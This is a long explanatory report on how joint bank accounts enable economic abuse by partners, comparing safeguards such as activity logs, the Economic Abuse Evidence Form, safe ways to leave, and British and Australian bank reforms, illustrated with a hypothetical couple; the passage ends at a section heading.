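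A bank's version could start with the people and devices that can use the account, then show where else the customer's cards and financial data are in use. If it also listed branch visits and phone calls, as Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest, the customer might see a 20-minute call she never made. The app could then suggest next steps, such as contacting the bank or starting a dispute. The researchers think such checks would be especially useful when someone opens an account or when a payment sets off the bank's fraud rules.

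An abuser could run the same check. If it listed every device on a joint account, he could discover that his partner had a second phone. Each partner should therefore see only the devices on their own login and the names of everyone who can use the joint account. He could still see her devices if he signed in as her. A survivor must also be able to finish the check without changing anything. Ortega Pérez and colleagues point out that removing an abuser may not be safe, even when she needs to know whether he has been in the account.

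### A shared evidence log

An activity log records what happened in an account. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose a different kind of log, a shared evidence log that would help a customer make her case. It would list what to show for each kind of attack and state the standard the evidence must meet. They also suggest that complaint forms ask how the customer knew the suspected abuser and what outcome she wanted, and that software point out missing documents.

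For a credit card that a customer did not open, the list might include the date of the application and the phone number, email and postal address on it. The lender has all of these, so it should add them to the evidence log itself. Otherwise the customer would only have a clearer list of information she cannot obtain.

How much a bank needs to know depends on what a survivor is asking for. British guidance favours believing survivors. Garrett's *Good practice guide for financial services*, written for Surviving Economic Abuse, says firms should not expect survivors to supply evidence of abuse or contact the police. Survivors and bank employees in the workshop also agreed that the lack of a police report should not prevent a bank from helping. The Fairness Group's *Economic Abuse Toolkit V2*, which advises British public bodies on collecting debts, tells them to gather information in order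 to choose the right support, not to "prove" the abuse.

A bank can follow this advice when a survivor asks for a safer way to receive letters or a pause in debt collection, because a mistake would cost it little. Deciding who owes a £10,000 loan is harder. The Fairness Group recommends a 60-day pause on payments and enforcement while the organisation works out who is liable. A bank could use that time to examine its own logs.

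### The Economic Abuse Evidence Form

In Britain, debt advisers can already use the Economic Abuse Evidence Form to explain the abuse on a survivor's behalf. Money Advice Plus, a debt-advice charity, devised the form and piloted it with Surviving Economic Abuse. The adviser describes the abuse and its effects, then sends the form to each creditor with a request, such as writing off a debt. According to the Fairness Group, clients of the debt-advice provider PayPlan who have experienced economic abuse have six debts on average, so the form could spare them from having to explain the abuse repeatedly.

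In the pilot, creditors took an average of 13 days to decide on requests with the form and 63 days on those without it. They asked for more information in 15% of cases with the form and 35% without it. Garrett also reports that creditors wrote off more than £650,000 of coerced debt. The results are encouraging, but Garrett does not say that the two sets of cases were alike. Trained advisers may have prepared the requests with the form better in other ways, and creditors in the pilot had received training on economic abuse.

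Twenty-five financial firms had adopted the form by October 2025, and it had helped more than 400 survivors. HSBC UK was working with the two charities to adapt it for joint mortgages. The Fairness Group's guidance, updated in April 2026, describes the form's national use in financial services and pilots in central and local government. In *Supporting Customers through specialist interventions*, the Money and Pensions Service, a public body, tells creditors to agree with advisers that the form will trigger steps such as pausing collections, waiving fees and reviewing what appears on the customer's credit file.

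A survivor cannot fill in the form herself, so access to trained advisers limits how many people it can help. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Economic Abuse Evidence Form*, a web page from about 2024, lists ten trained advice organisations and says an eleventh will follow, with no plans at that point for more. The Fairness Group cites an estimate that 1.6 million British adults experienced coerced debt in the year to November 2024, so 400 cases is a very small share. Because the form deals with debts, it would not by itself help Nadia recover £1,800 from a joint account.

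### What an abuser could learn from the log

An abuser who has his partner's password could learn much more from a detailed log than from a bank statement. He could see that she signed in from her sister's town, or that she has moved her banking from the evenings, when he is at home, to lunchtime. The most dangerous entries may be those that record her contact with the bank, such as a 14-minute call to its domestic abuse team.

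Requests for help should therefore stay out of any log that a customer can open in the app. For example, according to Garrett, Monzo customers can tell the bank about abuse through a tool in the app that leaves no trace in the chat history. Monzo can still put a note on the account so that the customer does not have to explain again.

An abuser can also obtain staff notes through a subject access request, which in Britain lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. A note saying that Mark forced Nadia to take out a loan contains information about both of them. The Fairness Group tells public bodies to involve expert staff when an abuser makes such a request, and not to share a survivor's information with joint account holders. Banks need to take the same care before they export a joint account's records.

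### Reading, exporting, deleting and keeping entries

The table compares a simple rule for each decision with a safer one. The 90-day period is only an example.

| Decision | Simple rule | Safer rule | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read entries? | Both partners can read everything. | Both can read payments and changes to the joint account. Each can read only their own logins and devices. | He can sign in as her. |
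| Who can export them? | Anyone who is signed in can download the whole log. | Trained staff check who is asking and send a copy of the entries that person may read to a safe address. | He can force her to ask for a copy. |
| Who can delete them? | Either partner can. | Nobody can, but staff can hide sensitive entries from the app. | He may notice a gap. |
| How long do they last? | The bank deletes everything after 90 days. | The app shows 90 days, and the bank keeps older entries for several years. | More data could leak. |

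If customers could delete log entries, an abuser could turn off the alerts and then delete the record of having done so. Letting customers hide entries themselves would be almost as bad, because an abuser could hide the entry showing that he had added his fingerprint. Staff should be able to hide the record of a call to the abuse team, but they should never hide a change in access from the person it affects.

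Deleting log entries after 90 days would favour an abuser who can hide things for longer. Such a log would have lost most of the entries from the three years in which the wife hid a credit card's statements. Banks can often retrieve older records than customers expect. One survivor quoted by Garrett asked HSBC for old statements for a legal dispute, expecting five years of them, and staff found statements going back to 2006. Activity logs contain more private detail than statements, so a bank would need a stronger reason to keep them that long.

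Banks also have to decide whether to log each time someone views the account without changing anything. A record that Mark opened the transaction list 40 times on the day Nadia moved out would help document monitoring, which otherwise leaves little evidence. But if both of them could read these entries, Mark might have noticed Nadia checking the account often before she moved out and guessed that she was preparing to leave. The bank could keep these entries out of the app and let trained staff decide, case by case, whether to release them.

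## How can someone leave a shared account safely?

Garrett warns that an abuser is most likely to seriously injure or kill a survivor during the year after she flees. Economic abuse can also get worse then. A joint account makes economic abuse easier because the abuser still has all the rights of an owner. He can spend the money, use the overdraft and refuse to close the account.

The charity Surviving Economic Abuse interviewed 21 survivors for *Survivors' needs* (2025), all of whom had help from specialist organisations. Some could not close their joint accounts, and some financial firms had given a survivor's new address to the abuser. The charity believes women return to an abusive partner mainly because of continued interference and lack of money.

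Debts can last for years after a couple separates. The Fuller Project's *She escaped her husband’s physical violence* describes Jean, a Californian woman who met a bankruptcy lawyer two years after separating. She and her ex-partner owed more than $140,000, and most of the credit cards were in her name. When she told her card company about the abuse, it apologized but did nothing.

Routine letters can be just as dangerous. In a story that Royal and colleagues used in their workshop, a closing statement revealed a survivor's new address. Other companies can also reveal a new address. Catherine Fitzpatrick found that Australian survivors feared this would happen through utility accounts, according to AAP's *Abusers using utilities accounts to punish victims*.

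To see where a safer design would help, suppose Nadia and Mark Reed, the couple in the activity log example, live in Britain and Nadia decides to leave. Their joint account holds £2,400 and has an agreed overdraft of £1,000. Her wages go into it on the 28th, and an £850 mortgage payment leaves it on the 1st. Mark also has a second card on her credit card account. The steps below assume she has time to prepare. A survivor in immediate danger should get to safety before dealing with the bank.

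### Planning with an advocate

Nadia starts by talking to a domestic abuse advocate about what Mark is likely to notice and how he might react. Refuge's *Joint Account Guide* recommends planning for this before changing any security settings, because a change might alert an abuser and lead him to escalate. It also recommends using a safe device, such as a friend's phone or a library computer. Mark could find a record of the call or the web page on Nadia's own phone.

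Many support websites have a quick-exit button that replaces the page with a harmless one, such as Google's homepage. The British government's version is called "Exit this page". MoJ Digital's *Trauma-Informed Design* (2023) traces it to March 2020, when a member of the justice ministry's digital team realised that people seeking legal aid for domestic abuse could be at risk while using the ministry's website.

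A quick exit button helps if Mark walks into the room, but not if he checks the phone afterwards. WESNET's *Exit this site quickly* warns that the button does not stop someone from checking the browser history. On the website of Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC), the back button can reopen the page, according to the commission's *Quick Exit Button*. *Click Here to Exit*, a study of exit mechanisms on 323 mobile and 404 desktop sites, found that some buttons also remove the page from the history.

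Nadia could delete the browser history, but *Using quick exit button*, from the Police Service of Northern Ireland, warns that an empty history may look suspicious and suggests removing only the pages she wants to keep private. According to Surviving Economic Abuse's *Separating your finances*, the Co-operative Bank has an economic abuse pop-up that does not appear in the browser history. Even this would not help if Mark had installed software that recorded her screen. A website should explain these limits next to its quick exit button, before she reads anything that could put her at risk.

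When Nadia is ready to contact her bank, a call at the wrong time could expose her. HSBC UK lets customers request a call at a safe time. The bank calls from an unknown number, asks whether it is safe to talk, and hangs up if the answer is no. Bank of Ireland customers can choose a safe word to use if someone comes in during the call. Mark may still notice the call or answer it himself, so staff should not mention abuse or the bank's name until they know who is on the line.

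### Money for the first few days

Nadia needs money for travel, food and somewhere to stay. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Preparing to leave an abuser* warns that an unusual withdrawal from an account the abuser can see may reveal her plan. The statement may also show which cash machine she used, so the guide suggests withdrawing money near her current home rather than near her destination.

Some banks offer grants to survivors. TSB's Flee Fund gives the bank's customers up to £500, and since August 2024 they have been able to apply by video if they cannot get to a branch. NatWest and the charity SafeLives fund grants of up to £500 through their Circle Fund, which works with 130 support services. Garrett reports that the Circle Fund has helped more than 4,000 survivors since 2021.

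This shows that the money reaches people, but not how many would otherwise have stayed or gone back. In the United States, people who received grants from the nonprofit FreeFrom said the money made it easier to leave or to pay for emergencies without contacting the abuser. A grant of £500 may pay for a train and a few nights in a cheap hotel, but it will rarely cover a deposit on a flat. If the bank paid the grant into the joint account, Mark would see it, so staff should ask where to send it before they approve it.

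### A separate account

Nadia then opens an account in her own name. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Opening a new bank account safely* suggests using a different bank, because staff at the old one might accidentally link the new account to the joint one and reveal her details. The guide cites a Citizens Advice finding that abusers had hidden, opened or intercepted the post of 47% of survivors, so Nadia uses her sister's address. Some banks also accept a refuge's PO box.

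Someone leaving an abusive partner may not have their passport. Banks that sign the Financial Abuse Code, a voluntary code from the trade body UK Finance, have agreed to accept other identification, such as a letter from a refuge or social worker, when abuse has left a customer without the usual documents. This does not always work. A support worker told Surviving Economic Abuse about a woman who had only a photo of her passport. The bank refused it, and she waited about a year for a new passport and an account.

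Another woman's abuser opened her account on his laptop, went with her to the bank when she proved her identity, and then used the account to hold large sums. A bank could make this harder by speaking to every new customer alone, in person or by video, before opening the account.

Nadia also wants a sort code not tied to a branch, in case Mark later pays child maintenance into the account. Monzo gives one to every new customer. Starling has no branches, so all its sort codes are the same. TSB can provide an untraceable code as part of its support for survivors, but a code that everyone receives is safer, because nobody has to explain why they want it.

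Confirmation of payee checks the name a sender enters against the name on the account, so Mark could use it to test whether an account belongs to Nadia. Allied Irish Bank lets personal customers opt out, and Starling can turn the check off for survivors.

A credit check could also reveal to Mark which bank Nadia uses. The joint overdraft and mortgage link the couple's credit files. If Nadia applies for credit and the lender checks Mark's file as well as hers, then for the next 12 months his report will show her name, the lender and the date. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Supporting customers to separate their finances from an abuser*, a guide for bank staff, says this does not usually reveal her address. A basic account is less likely to cause the problem because it has no overdraft. For any other account, before she applies, the bank should tell her what a linked person might see.

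### Wages, benefits and records

Moving Nadia's wages is harder to hide, because Mark will notice on the 28th if none of them arrive. Good Shepherd NZ's *Before you end an abusive relationship* suggests asking an employer to redirect all or part of a person's pay. If Mark does not know exactly what she earns, she could send her overtime to the new account now and move the rest on the first payday after she leaves. A payroll system could let her set that date in advance and send the confirmation only to her.

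Changes to benefits need similar timing. If the payments go into an account Mark uses, the benefits office may agree to redirect them to another account on the day she leaves. If the claim is joint, reporting the separation can also change what Mark receives, and he would then know that she had reported it.

Before she goes, Nadia copies her bank statements, payslips, mortgage papers and identity documents. Mark might notice if the originals were missing or find photos on her phone, but the Bright Sky app lets survivors upload photos without saving them on the device. Banks that follow the Financial Abuse Code may also tell her about accounts and debts in her name that she does not know about. They should do this in a private conversation or by writing to the safe address, because Mark could see an emailed statement and realise she is planning to leave.

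### Contact details and cards

Nadia changes her address and phone number at her old bank only when she needs to. She is still a joint owner, so her new address could appear on a letter to Mark or on a profile page he can open. Staff can flag the account so that colleagues take extra care, and Garrett suggests that banks suspend letters about joint products when sending them is unsafe. But the flag only helps if someone reads it, and Nadia could miss a warning about the overdraft if the bank suspends letters.

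A better system would store a separate address for each owner and never print one owner's address on a letter to the other. Before closing a joint account, the bank could also show Nadia exactly what the final statement to Mark will contain.

Nadia then has to remove Mark's access to her credit. In Britain, a credit card account belongs to one person, even if a partner has a second card on it, so she can ask the card company to cancel Mark's card without his consent. He will find out when a shop declines it, perhaps while she is still at home. She can wait until she has left, but he can keep adding to her debt until the card is cancelled.

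The app should explain this before she decides:

> If you cancel Mark's card, his next payment will fail. We will not send him a message, but he will probably notice. You can cancel it now, choose a later date or ask us to call you at a safe time.

A survivor can sometimes limit a partner's spending without cancelling the card. One woman told Surviving Economic Abuse that her partner was using her bank card. She asked her local branch to block any spending from a certain area, and the staff helped her do it. A bank could offer the same restriction in its app, but it would help less if the couple live together, because they would usually shop in the same places.

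After she leaves, Nadia changes her passwords, PINs and the answers to her security questions. She also stops using the joint card. UK Finance's *It's your money* notes that a statement can show where a customer used a cash machine or paid in a shop, so one purchase near her sister's house could reveal her location even if she has an anonymous sort code.

### Dividing the balance

NNEDV's *Financial safety planning* suggests that survivors in the United States take at least half of any joint money as soon as they leave, or 75% if they are leaving with children. It also suggests recording how they spend it, since someone may later ask them to account for it. The right amount in Britain will depend on the couple's circumstances, so Nadia should get legal advice if she can.

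If Nadia takes £1,200, half the balance, Mark can still withdraw the other £1,200 and borrow £1,000 on the overdraft. The bank can then ask Nadia to repay the full £1,000. Taking her half therefore protects her only if the bank also removes the unused overdraft or stops further withdrawals. The table lists her main options.

| Option | Who has to agree | What Mark would notice | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
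| Freeze the account | Nadia can ask. Lifting the freeze usually needs both of them. | His card stops working. | Bills go unpaid, and neither partner can withdraw money. |
| Require both to approve payments | Some banks will make the change for one partner. | He needs her approval to pay for things. | He can refuse her payments too. |
| Close the account | Normally both, but some banks will accept one if the balance is zero. | The account closes, and he may receive a final statement. | They must pay off any overdraft first. |
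| Remove Nadia from the account | This depends on the bank. | Her name disappears from the account. | She may still owe money from before she left. |

Surviving Economic Abuse tells survivors to consider withdrawing money before they ask for a freeze, because they will not be able to afterwards. A freeze also blocks bill payments, so if Nadia freezes the account on 30 April, the £850 mortgage payment on 1 May will fail. The couple could then fall behind on the mortgage even though the account holds enough to pay it. A freeze that still let agreed household bills through would avoid this.

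The charity's advice on closing accounts dates from 2022 and 2023 and refers to the 2021 version of the Financial Abuse Code. UK Finance published a new version in April 2025, according to Credit Connect's *Eight lenders sign up to UK Finance’s Financial Abuse code*. Nadia should therefore ask her bank what it does now. The proposed button for splitting a balance at one partner's request would make this step quicker but would not settle any debts.

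### Debts after a divorce agreement

The charity's guide for bank staff suggests two ways to deal with a joint overdraft. If both partners used it, the bank might split the debt equally. If the abuser ran it up or forced his partner to borrow, the bank could transfer the whole debt to him and remove her from the account. If Mark had borrowed £600 on the overdraft, Nadia would owe £300 under the first approach and nothing under the second. The bank would have to work out who spent the money, and a transfer Mark made with Nadia's login might look like her own spending.

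Banks have little official guidance on when to separate joint loans and overdrafts. UK Finance's *From Control to Financial Freedom* (2024) notes that no law or regulation explains how to do so without an agreement or a financial remedy order (a court order dividing a couple's finances).

A divorce agreement may not be enough to get someone removed from a joint account. In one of the American complaints that Bhattacharya and colleagues analysed, the agreement made the complainant's ex-husband responsible for the account and its debt, but the bank still would not remove the complainant as a joint holder. The complainant believed they were no longer liable for anything borrowed since the separation.

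The bank may have disagreed because a divorce agreement settles which spouse should pay but does not normally change the couple's contract with the bank. If the ex-husband stopped paying, the bank might still pursue the complainant, who would have to recover the money from him. But the bank could have stopped new borrowing while it decided who owed the existing debt. It could also have told the complainant which document it needed to remove them from the account.

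Requiring the other partner's signature can make the problem impossible to solve. Another complainant could not submit any documents without the signature of an abusive ex-husband of 14 years. He refused to help, even though the problem was damaging both their credit reports. A bank should be able to act on a court order without the abuser's signature.

Nadia should speak to a debt adviser before she agrees to repay anything or chooses a formal debt solution. Some solutions could expose her address. Garrett reports that Nationwide and Refuge want the government to make the Individual Insolvency Register private for this reason.

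Until the couple have dealt with their joint debts, lenders may look at Mark's credit history when Nadia applies for credit. Once no active joint credit remains, she can ask the credit reference agencies for a "notice of disassociation", which removes the financial link between them. She can also ask for one if the joint debts are in default, or if the mortgage is the only joint credit left and the couple have lived apart for six months. She should tell the agencies not to share her new address.

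### Why a mortgage cannot be split in half

A bank can split £2,400 into two payments of £1,200, but it cannot split a joint mortgage that way. Both partners are normally liable for the whole debt, and the lender can usually repossess the home if they stop paying.

Suppose Nadia and Mark's home is worth £250,000 and they owe £180,000 on the mortgage. To split the remaining £70,000 equally, they would have to sell the home, or one of them would have to raise the money to buy out the other. If they instead agreed to pay half the mortgage each and Mark stopped paying his £425 a month, the lender could still ask Nadia for the full £850.

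If the lender took either Nadia's or Mark's name off the loan, the remaining borrower might not be able to afford the payments alone. Removing Mark's name also would not by itself make Nadia the sole owner of the home. The lender has duties to both borrowers, and a family court may be deciding who gets the property.

An abuser can use a joint mortgage to keep a partner trapped by stopping payments, refusing to agree to a cheaper interest rate or blocking a sale. One survivor in the workshop run by Royal and colleagues said, "You can't even pay your way out." Surviving Economic Abuse (2024) found that one in eight women in the UK who had held a joint mortgage in the previous two years had experienced this kind of abuse from a current or former partner, equivalent to more than 750,000 people.

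Garrett suggests changing mortgage terms so that, in exceptional cases, a lender could act without the consent of a borrower who is causing economic harm and putting repayment at risk. This could let Nadia move to a lower interest rate without Mark's signature. Selling a home without a borrower's consent is harder to justify, because an innocent person could lose their home by mistake, so a court would still need to decide whether to allow a sale.

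### One partner's decision or both?

Requiring both partners to agree before either can leave a joint account protects each from being cut off without warning, but it also lets an abuser keep a partner in the account by not agreeing. Accord Mortgages' *Financial and economic abuse* lists deliberately blocking the closure of a joint account as a form of financial abuse.

Letting one partner decide removes this veto, but an abuser can also use that power against a survivor. One woman told Surviving Economic Abuse that her bank had closed her account after her ex-husband falsely claimed that she had left the country. She could then open only a basic account, which gave her access to cash but not card payments. She had to use her teenage children's accounts and cards, and said she felt "very compromised as a parent". The bank should have checked with her before acting on his claim.

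A freeze can be even worse for a survivor because one partner can start it but both usually have to agree to end it. If Mark suspected that Nadia was leaving, he could freeze the joint account the day before she planned to withdraw her half. He might have money elsewhere, while she would have to ask him to release hers. A safer design would let each partner withdraw a fixed amount for living costs during the freeze and have staff review the freeze within a few days.

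A better rule for joint accounts would let either partner leave but not remove the other. When Nadia left, the bank would pay her share into her new account and block further borrowing on the overdraft. Mark would keep his share and could still use the account to pay bills. If Mark left first, Nadia would have the same protection. Both would remain liable for earlier borrowing unless the bank or a court decided otherwise.

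This rule would stop Mark from closing the account while Nadia was at the supermarket, but he could still leave just before the mortgage payment was due. The bank would therefore have to set aside money for the next round of bills before paying out either share, and tell the remaining partner about the change on the day it happened. If Nadia was the one leaving, she should be able to choose that day, and the message to Mark should leave out her new bank and address.

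## What have banks changed, and did it help?

Dozens of Australian banks now forbid customers from using an account to control or harm someone, and British banks have added help for survivors who ask for it. But few banks have changed what a joint account holder can see or do alone. The figures banks have published mostly cover their own actions, so we can learn little from them about what happened to survivors afterwards.

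### Fitzpatrick's requests

Many of the Australian changes follow requests in *Designed to disrupt*, a 2022 discussion paper on redesigning bank products that Catherine Fitzpatrick wrote for the Centre for Women's Economic Safety. She thought Australian banks had become much better at helping customers who disclosed abuse, but most of that help came after the harm. To get banks to act earlier, she borrowed from the safety-by-design principles that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published for online services in 2019.

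The Commissioner has three principles: the provider is responsible for safety, users should have power and autonomy, and companies should be transparent and accountable. Under the first, bank staff would look for ways to misuse a joint account before any customer reports misuse. The second would support giving each partner a separate login, which Fitzpatrick also asked for. Under the third, a bank would publish its rules on abuse and what it does when somebody breaks them. According to the Parliament of Australia, Fitzpatrick wanted the finance industry to develop its own version of the principles, with a tool for checking whether a product could be misused.

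Fitzpatrick's first request, in 2022, was for banks to state in their terms and conditions that customers must not use accounts for abuse (Women's Agenda, *Redesign banking products to protect women from financial abuse*). Her 2023 article with a law firm, *Combating the weaponisation of financial products*, urged banks more broadly to consider abuse at every stage of designing and selling a product.

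### New terms and conditions

A ban on financial abuse gives the bank contractual grounds to act when one partner empties a joint account, even though the payment was authorised. Staff can contact the customer about the misuse, warn him, or end his banking services. Fitzpatrick told the parliamentary inquiry that she wanted customers to know "there will be consequences".

Businesses have taken up this request quickly. Fitzpatrick counted more than 25 with such terms or policies in June 2024, including insurers and telephone companies. Her company's press release, *Financial services must evaluate products and overhaul joint accounts to combat financial abuse* (EIN Presswire, 2024), put the number at 45 by that December. The Australian Banking Association's *Banks and lenders unite to fight financial abuse* (2026) puts the number of banks alone at 40, with more than 20 million customers between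 them. Martin's *Customer-owned banks move to stop products being used for abuse* (2026) reports that 23 customer-owned banks had made the change by October 2026. These counts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

The 20 million are customers whose contracts contain the ban. Many will never read it, and a survivor benefits only if somebody at the bank discovers the abuse and acts. Acting can also put the survivor at risk. If the bank closes a joint account to punish one owner, the other may lose the account her wages are paid into and miss a rent payment. If it writes to an abuser the day after his partner visits a branch, he may guess that she reported him. Before a bank uses these terms, its staff need to ask the survivor in private how that would affect her.

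### The Australian inquiry

The parliamentary committee's December 2024 report made 61 recommendations, including several that would change products. The government would have to pass a law giving each joint account holder separate access and requiring banks to make sure both holders understood options such as "two to sign". The committee left it to the finance industry to develop a safety-by-design framework, set minimum standards for adding friction to applications, and agree on how to identify abusive payment messages.

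The committee wanted every mortgage lender to offer more than one offset account per mortgage. An offset account is a savings account whose balance reduces the interest on the mortgage. A couple who owe $300,000 and have $20,000 in an offset account pay interest on $280,000. If that account is their only one and they own it jointly, either partner can empty it. With two accounts, each partner can keep $10,000 separately and the couple still pay interest on $280,000. The committee thought lenders could readily make this change, and AMP, an Australian financial company, already offered two accounts.

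The committee also recommended strengthening an existing law, Australia's Design and Distribution Obligations, to cover customers affected by domestic violence and the ways abusers misuse products. The law requires financial companies to design products that suit their intended customers and to monitor the results. The Financial Rights Legal Centre told the inquiry that the regulator's guidance was too vague about vulnerable customers to have much influence on design. Fitzpatrick's company proposed a duty to take active steps against misuse, similar to employers' duty to prevent sexual harassment.

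The government replied to the inquiry on 14 October 2026. Carolino (2026), in *Federal government backs most financial abuse inquiry recommendations*, reports that it supported 58 of the 61 recommendations, either outright or "in principle", which commits it to much less than a bill would. The measures Carolino lists deal with tax and social security debts, child support, pensions, and people forced by a partner to become company directors. For example, family courts might be able to transfer a tax debt to the spouse who caused it. None of the measures would change who can see a joint account or withdraw from it. Arca, the consumer credit industry's association, complained that the government had taken almost two years and still offered no clear roadmap.

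Banks had started some of this work before the government responded. Westpac developed a safety-by-design toolkit and shared it with other banks, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Keeping banking customers safe from financial abuse* (2024). In January 2026, Fitzpatrick's company and four industry associations formed the Financial Safety Alliance, which plans to produce similar tools for more than 200 banks and lenders. That could help small banks that cannot afford their own design team. These tools are only aids to designing safer accounts, and neither announcement includes an example of an account feature that a bank changed as a result.

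The banking association also revised its guidance in September 2026. According to *Banks toughen financial abuse protections under new ABA guideline* (Martin, 2026), the guidance now covers safety by design and expects stronger protection when a customer gives someone else authority over an account. It also says customers should not have to repeat their story to several staff and should be able to agree on a safe way to stay in touch. The association describes its *Industry Guideline* (2026) as good practice for how banks "may" help, which leaves much to each bank's discretion.

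Banks have already made some small changes. Beyond Bank's callback form lets customers write a cover story for staff to use if the abuser answers the phone. The bank has also added a rapid-exit button to its web pages on financial abuse, and survivors can meet a lawyer or support worker in its branches. A visit to the bank is easy to explain to a suspicious partner, though he may insist on coming too.

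### The British code and the Consumer Duty

British banks work under a binding duty and a voluntary code, the Financial Abuse Code, which UK Finance revised in April 2025. Most of the help promised in the code begins once staff know or suspect that something is wrong, so the code does little for a survivor who has not told anyone. It also does not apply to banks that have not signed it.

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has applied to products on sale. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. They must also consider vulnerable customers when they design a product, and monitor how those customers fare. After so much research on joint accounts, a bank would struggle to argue that their misuse was unforeseeable. But the FCA does not tell banks to require two approvals or split a balance. A bank could argue that it meets the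 duty by training its staff and helping survivors who come forward, much as Australian banks could under their vaguely worded obligations.

Help with coerced debt still depends on the lender. In 2024, Which? reported that the charity Surviving Economic Abuse had found that abusers forced 60% of financial abuse victims into debt. On average, these victims owed £27,000 to five creditors. Banks in UK Finance said they were willing to write off such debts case by case, but the charity found that only one request in four succeeded.

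Ministers have encouraged banks to do more but have not required it. In October 2025, the City minister backed the charity's call for firms to give survivors consistent support (Mortgage Solutions, *City minister backs calls for financial services firms to build on economic abuse support*, 2025). The following month, the UK government's *Financial Inclusion Strategy* announced an industry working group on inclusive design. The group could take up joint accounts, though its stated purpose is to make products more accessible to people banks serve badly.

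Royal and colleagues asked financial firms in November 2025 to help pilot the ideas from their workshop. A year later, no bank appears to have announced a trial of split balances, safe mode or the "don't lend to me" flag. LBC's *Government's Financial Inclusion Strategy 'is far from the finished product'* reports that MPs on the Treasury Committee doubted whether voluntary pilots would achieve much without a way to expand and evaluate them. The MPs also pointed out that a pilot's start date does not show whether the pilot worked.

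### How banks look for abuse

The simplest filter blocks a payment if its message contains a word from a forbidden list. Australian banks intercepted more than 500,000 abusive transactions between 2020 and the release of *Designed to Disrupt*, according to SBS's *Australia's banks open to changes to prevent financial abuse*. This kind of filter works well against insults and threats in plain language, and unlike a button for hiding messages, it acts before the survivor sees the message.

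A word list misses private references, such as those one survivor in the British workshop received from her ex-partner. Adding his phrases to the list would not help, because they are harmless coming from anyone else.

A program can also examine the pattern of payments. Suppose Mark sends Nadia eleven payments of 1p in one evening, each with the name of a hotel where he once hurt her. The name looks harmless, but people rarely have a reason to send eleven pennies separately. The program could add up warning signs, such as tiny amounts, rapid repetition and payments that go only one way, and pass the case to a trained employee. The employee would still need Nadia to explain what the hotel meant. If Mark instead sent one message a month with a proper maintenance payment, the program might not detect a pattern.

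Spending is harder to interpret. EACH, an Australian support organisation, suggested to the inquiry that banks use AI to detect unusual account activity. But a program that detects only changes can classify control as normal and may flag an attempt to leave. For example, if a woman has transferred her wages to her partner every month for six years, the program may flag the month she keeps them. To detect control, the bank would need examples of controlling relationships that staff had identified with survivors' help, and most banks will have few.

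Even an accurate program would make many mistakes if serious abuse were rare among the accounts it checked. Suppose a bank checks 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 have a partner who controls their money. The program correctly flags 80% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 80% of 1,000 is 800.
- False flags: 2% of 99,000 is 1,980.
- Total flags: 2,780, of which about 29% are correct.

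These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. If the bank froze all 2,780 accounts, it would needlessly cut off nearly 2,000 people, and some of the 800 survivors would lose access to food money. A private call offering help would be much safer, if staff could tell who was listening. The program would also have missed 200 survivors, so the bank should never treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a customer is lying.

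Privacy law can limit what staff do when they suspect abuse. According to the National Law Review, submissions to the Australian inquiry argued that banks need a customer's explicit consent to record sensitive information. An employee who suspects abuse may therefore be unable to leave a note for the next employee. The committee asked the government to consider letting banks record a suspicion without consent. That would spare some survivors from having to explain their situation, but it would create a record they hadn't agreed to and that an abuser might try to obtain.

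### Did the warnings stop the abuse?

By one account, banks have warned, suspended or removed about 3,000 customers over abusive payment messages, and 90% of those warned at two of the banks stopped. The 90% figure does not prove that warnings work, because only the banks could have counted these customers and the result depends on how long they kept watching. A one-month check would count a man as a success even if he started again in the second month.

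Measuring a warning's effect also requires a comparison with similar people who weren't warned. Suppose a bank warns 100 people and 90 of them stop. If 70 out of 100 similar people would have stopped without a warning, perhaps because the argument had ended, the warning made a difference to 20. If hardly any would have stopped without one, it made a difference to nearly all 90.

The banks would also have seen only what passed through their own systems. An abuser could switch to text messages, pay from an account at another bank, or replace his threats with private references that the filter cannot recognise. He could also stop paying child maintenance, and the abusive messages sent with the payments would stop too. The warnings may still have helped. A survivor who no longer finds threats in her bank statement is better off even if her ex-partner still sends them by text, because she can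 block a phone number more easily than she can give up a payment she needs.

In a better test, some banks would introduce warnings a few months before others, and researchers would follow the senders for at least a year. The researchers would also need to ask the recipients, through a safe contact, whether the abuse had stopped, moved elsewhere or got worse.

After asking six banks, including four of the largest, the Australian Banking Association told the inquiry in August 2024 that about 37 banking services had ended because customers broke the new terms or sent abusive messages. A customer with three accounts might be counted three times, because the figure is for services. The total is small compared with the 500,000 intercepted transactions. This could mean that warnings usually worked, that banks were reluctant to act, or that they rarely found abuse other than in messages. The association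 did not report what happened to the partners of customers who lost their accounts.

A low count of known cases can also mislead. Defence Bank, which mainly serves Australian military personnel, told the inquiry that it had no recorded cases of financial abuse in 2024 and two suspected cases in 12 months. Australian Military Bank credited its safeguards for its low numbers. The committee was not reassured, because Defence Bank deals mostly with the person in the forces and may never speak to the spouse.

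The committee wanted a law requiring every bank to report how many customers it identifies as experiencing financial abuse. Under such a law, the numbers should rise at banks that improve their training, at least at first. Ranking banks by these numbers would then make the bank that notices the most abuse look the most dangerous. The committee also proposed regular reporting on how well products prevent abuse, which would be more useful, but people would first have to agree on what to measure.

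### Which safeguards exist, and which have evidence?

Banks have adopted at least part of each of the five safeguards. The table separates what customers can use now from what researchers or charities have tested.

| Safeguard | Available at some banks | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Control over what each user sees | Starling and Nationwide customers can hide payment messages. Up keeps partners' personal accounts private. Safe mode remains a proposal. | No known trial with survivors. |
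| Notice of access changes | Some banking apps sign the user out after a new fingerprint, but do not always explain why. | A laboratory study of other online services found that people often missed or misunderstood alerts. |
| Approval by both partners | NAB, Great Southern Bank, Secure Trust Bank and United Trust Bank offer it for joint accounts. | No known trial of its effect on abuse. |
| An activity log | BMO shows the last sign-in. A full log with a guided check remains a proposal. | Researchers tested whether logs on other online services were complete and accurate. |
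| Safe ways to leave | Some banks offer grants, safe callbacks and sort codes that do not reveal a branch. Splitting a balance at one partner's request remains a proposal. | The pilot of the Economic Abuse Evidence Form compared how quickly creditors responded. |

The evidence form has the strongest results, but they concern paperwork after the abuse. Banks have shown that they can build the other safeguards, but not what effect these have in abusive relationships.

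### Why banks hold back

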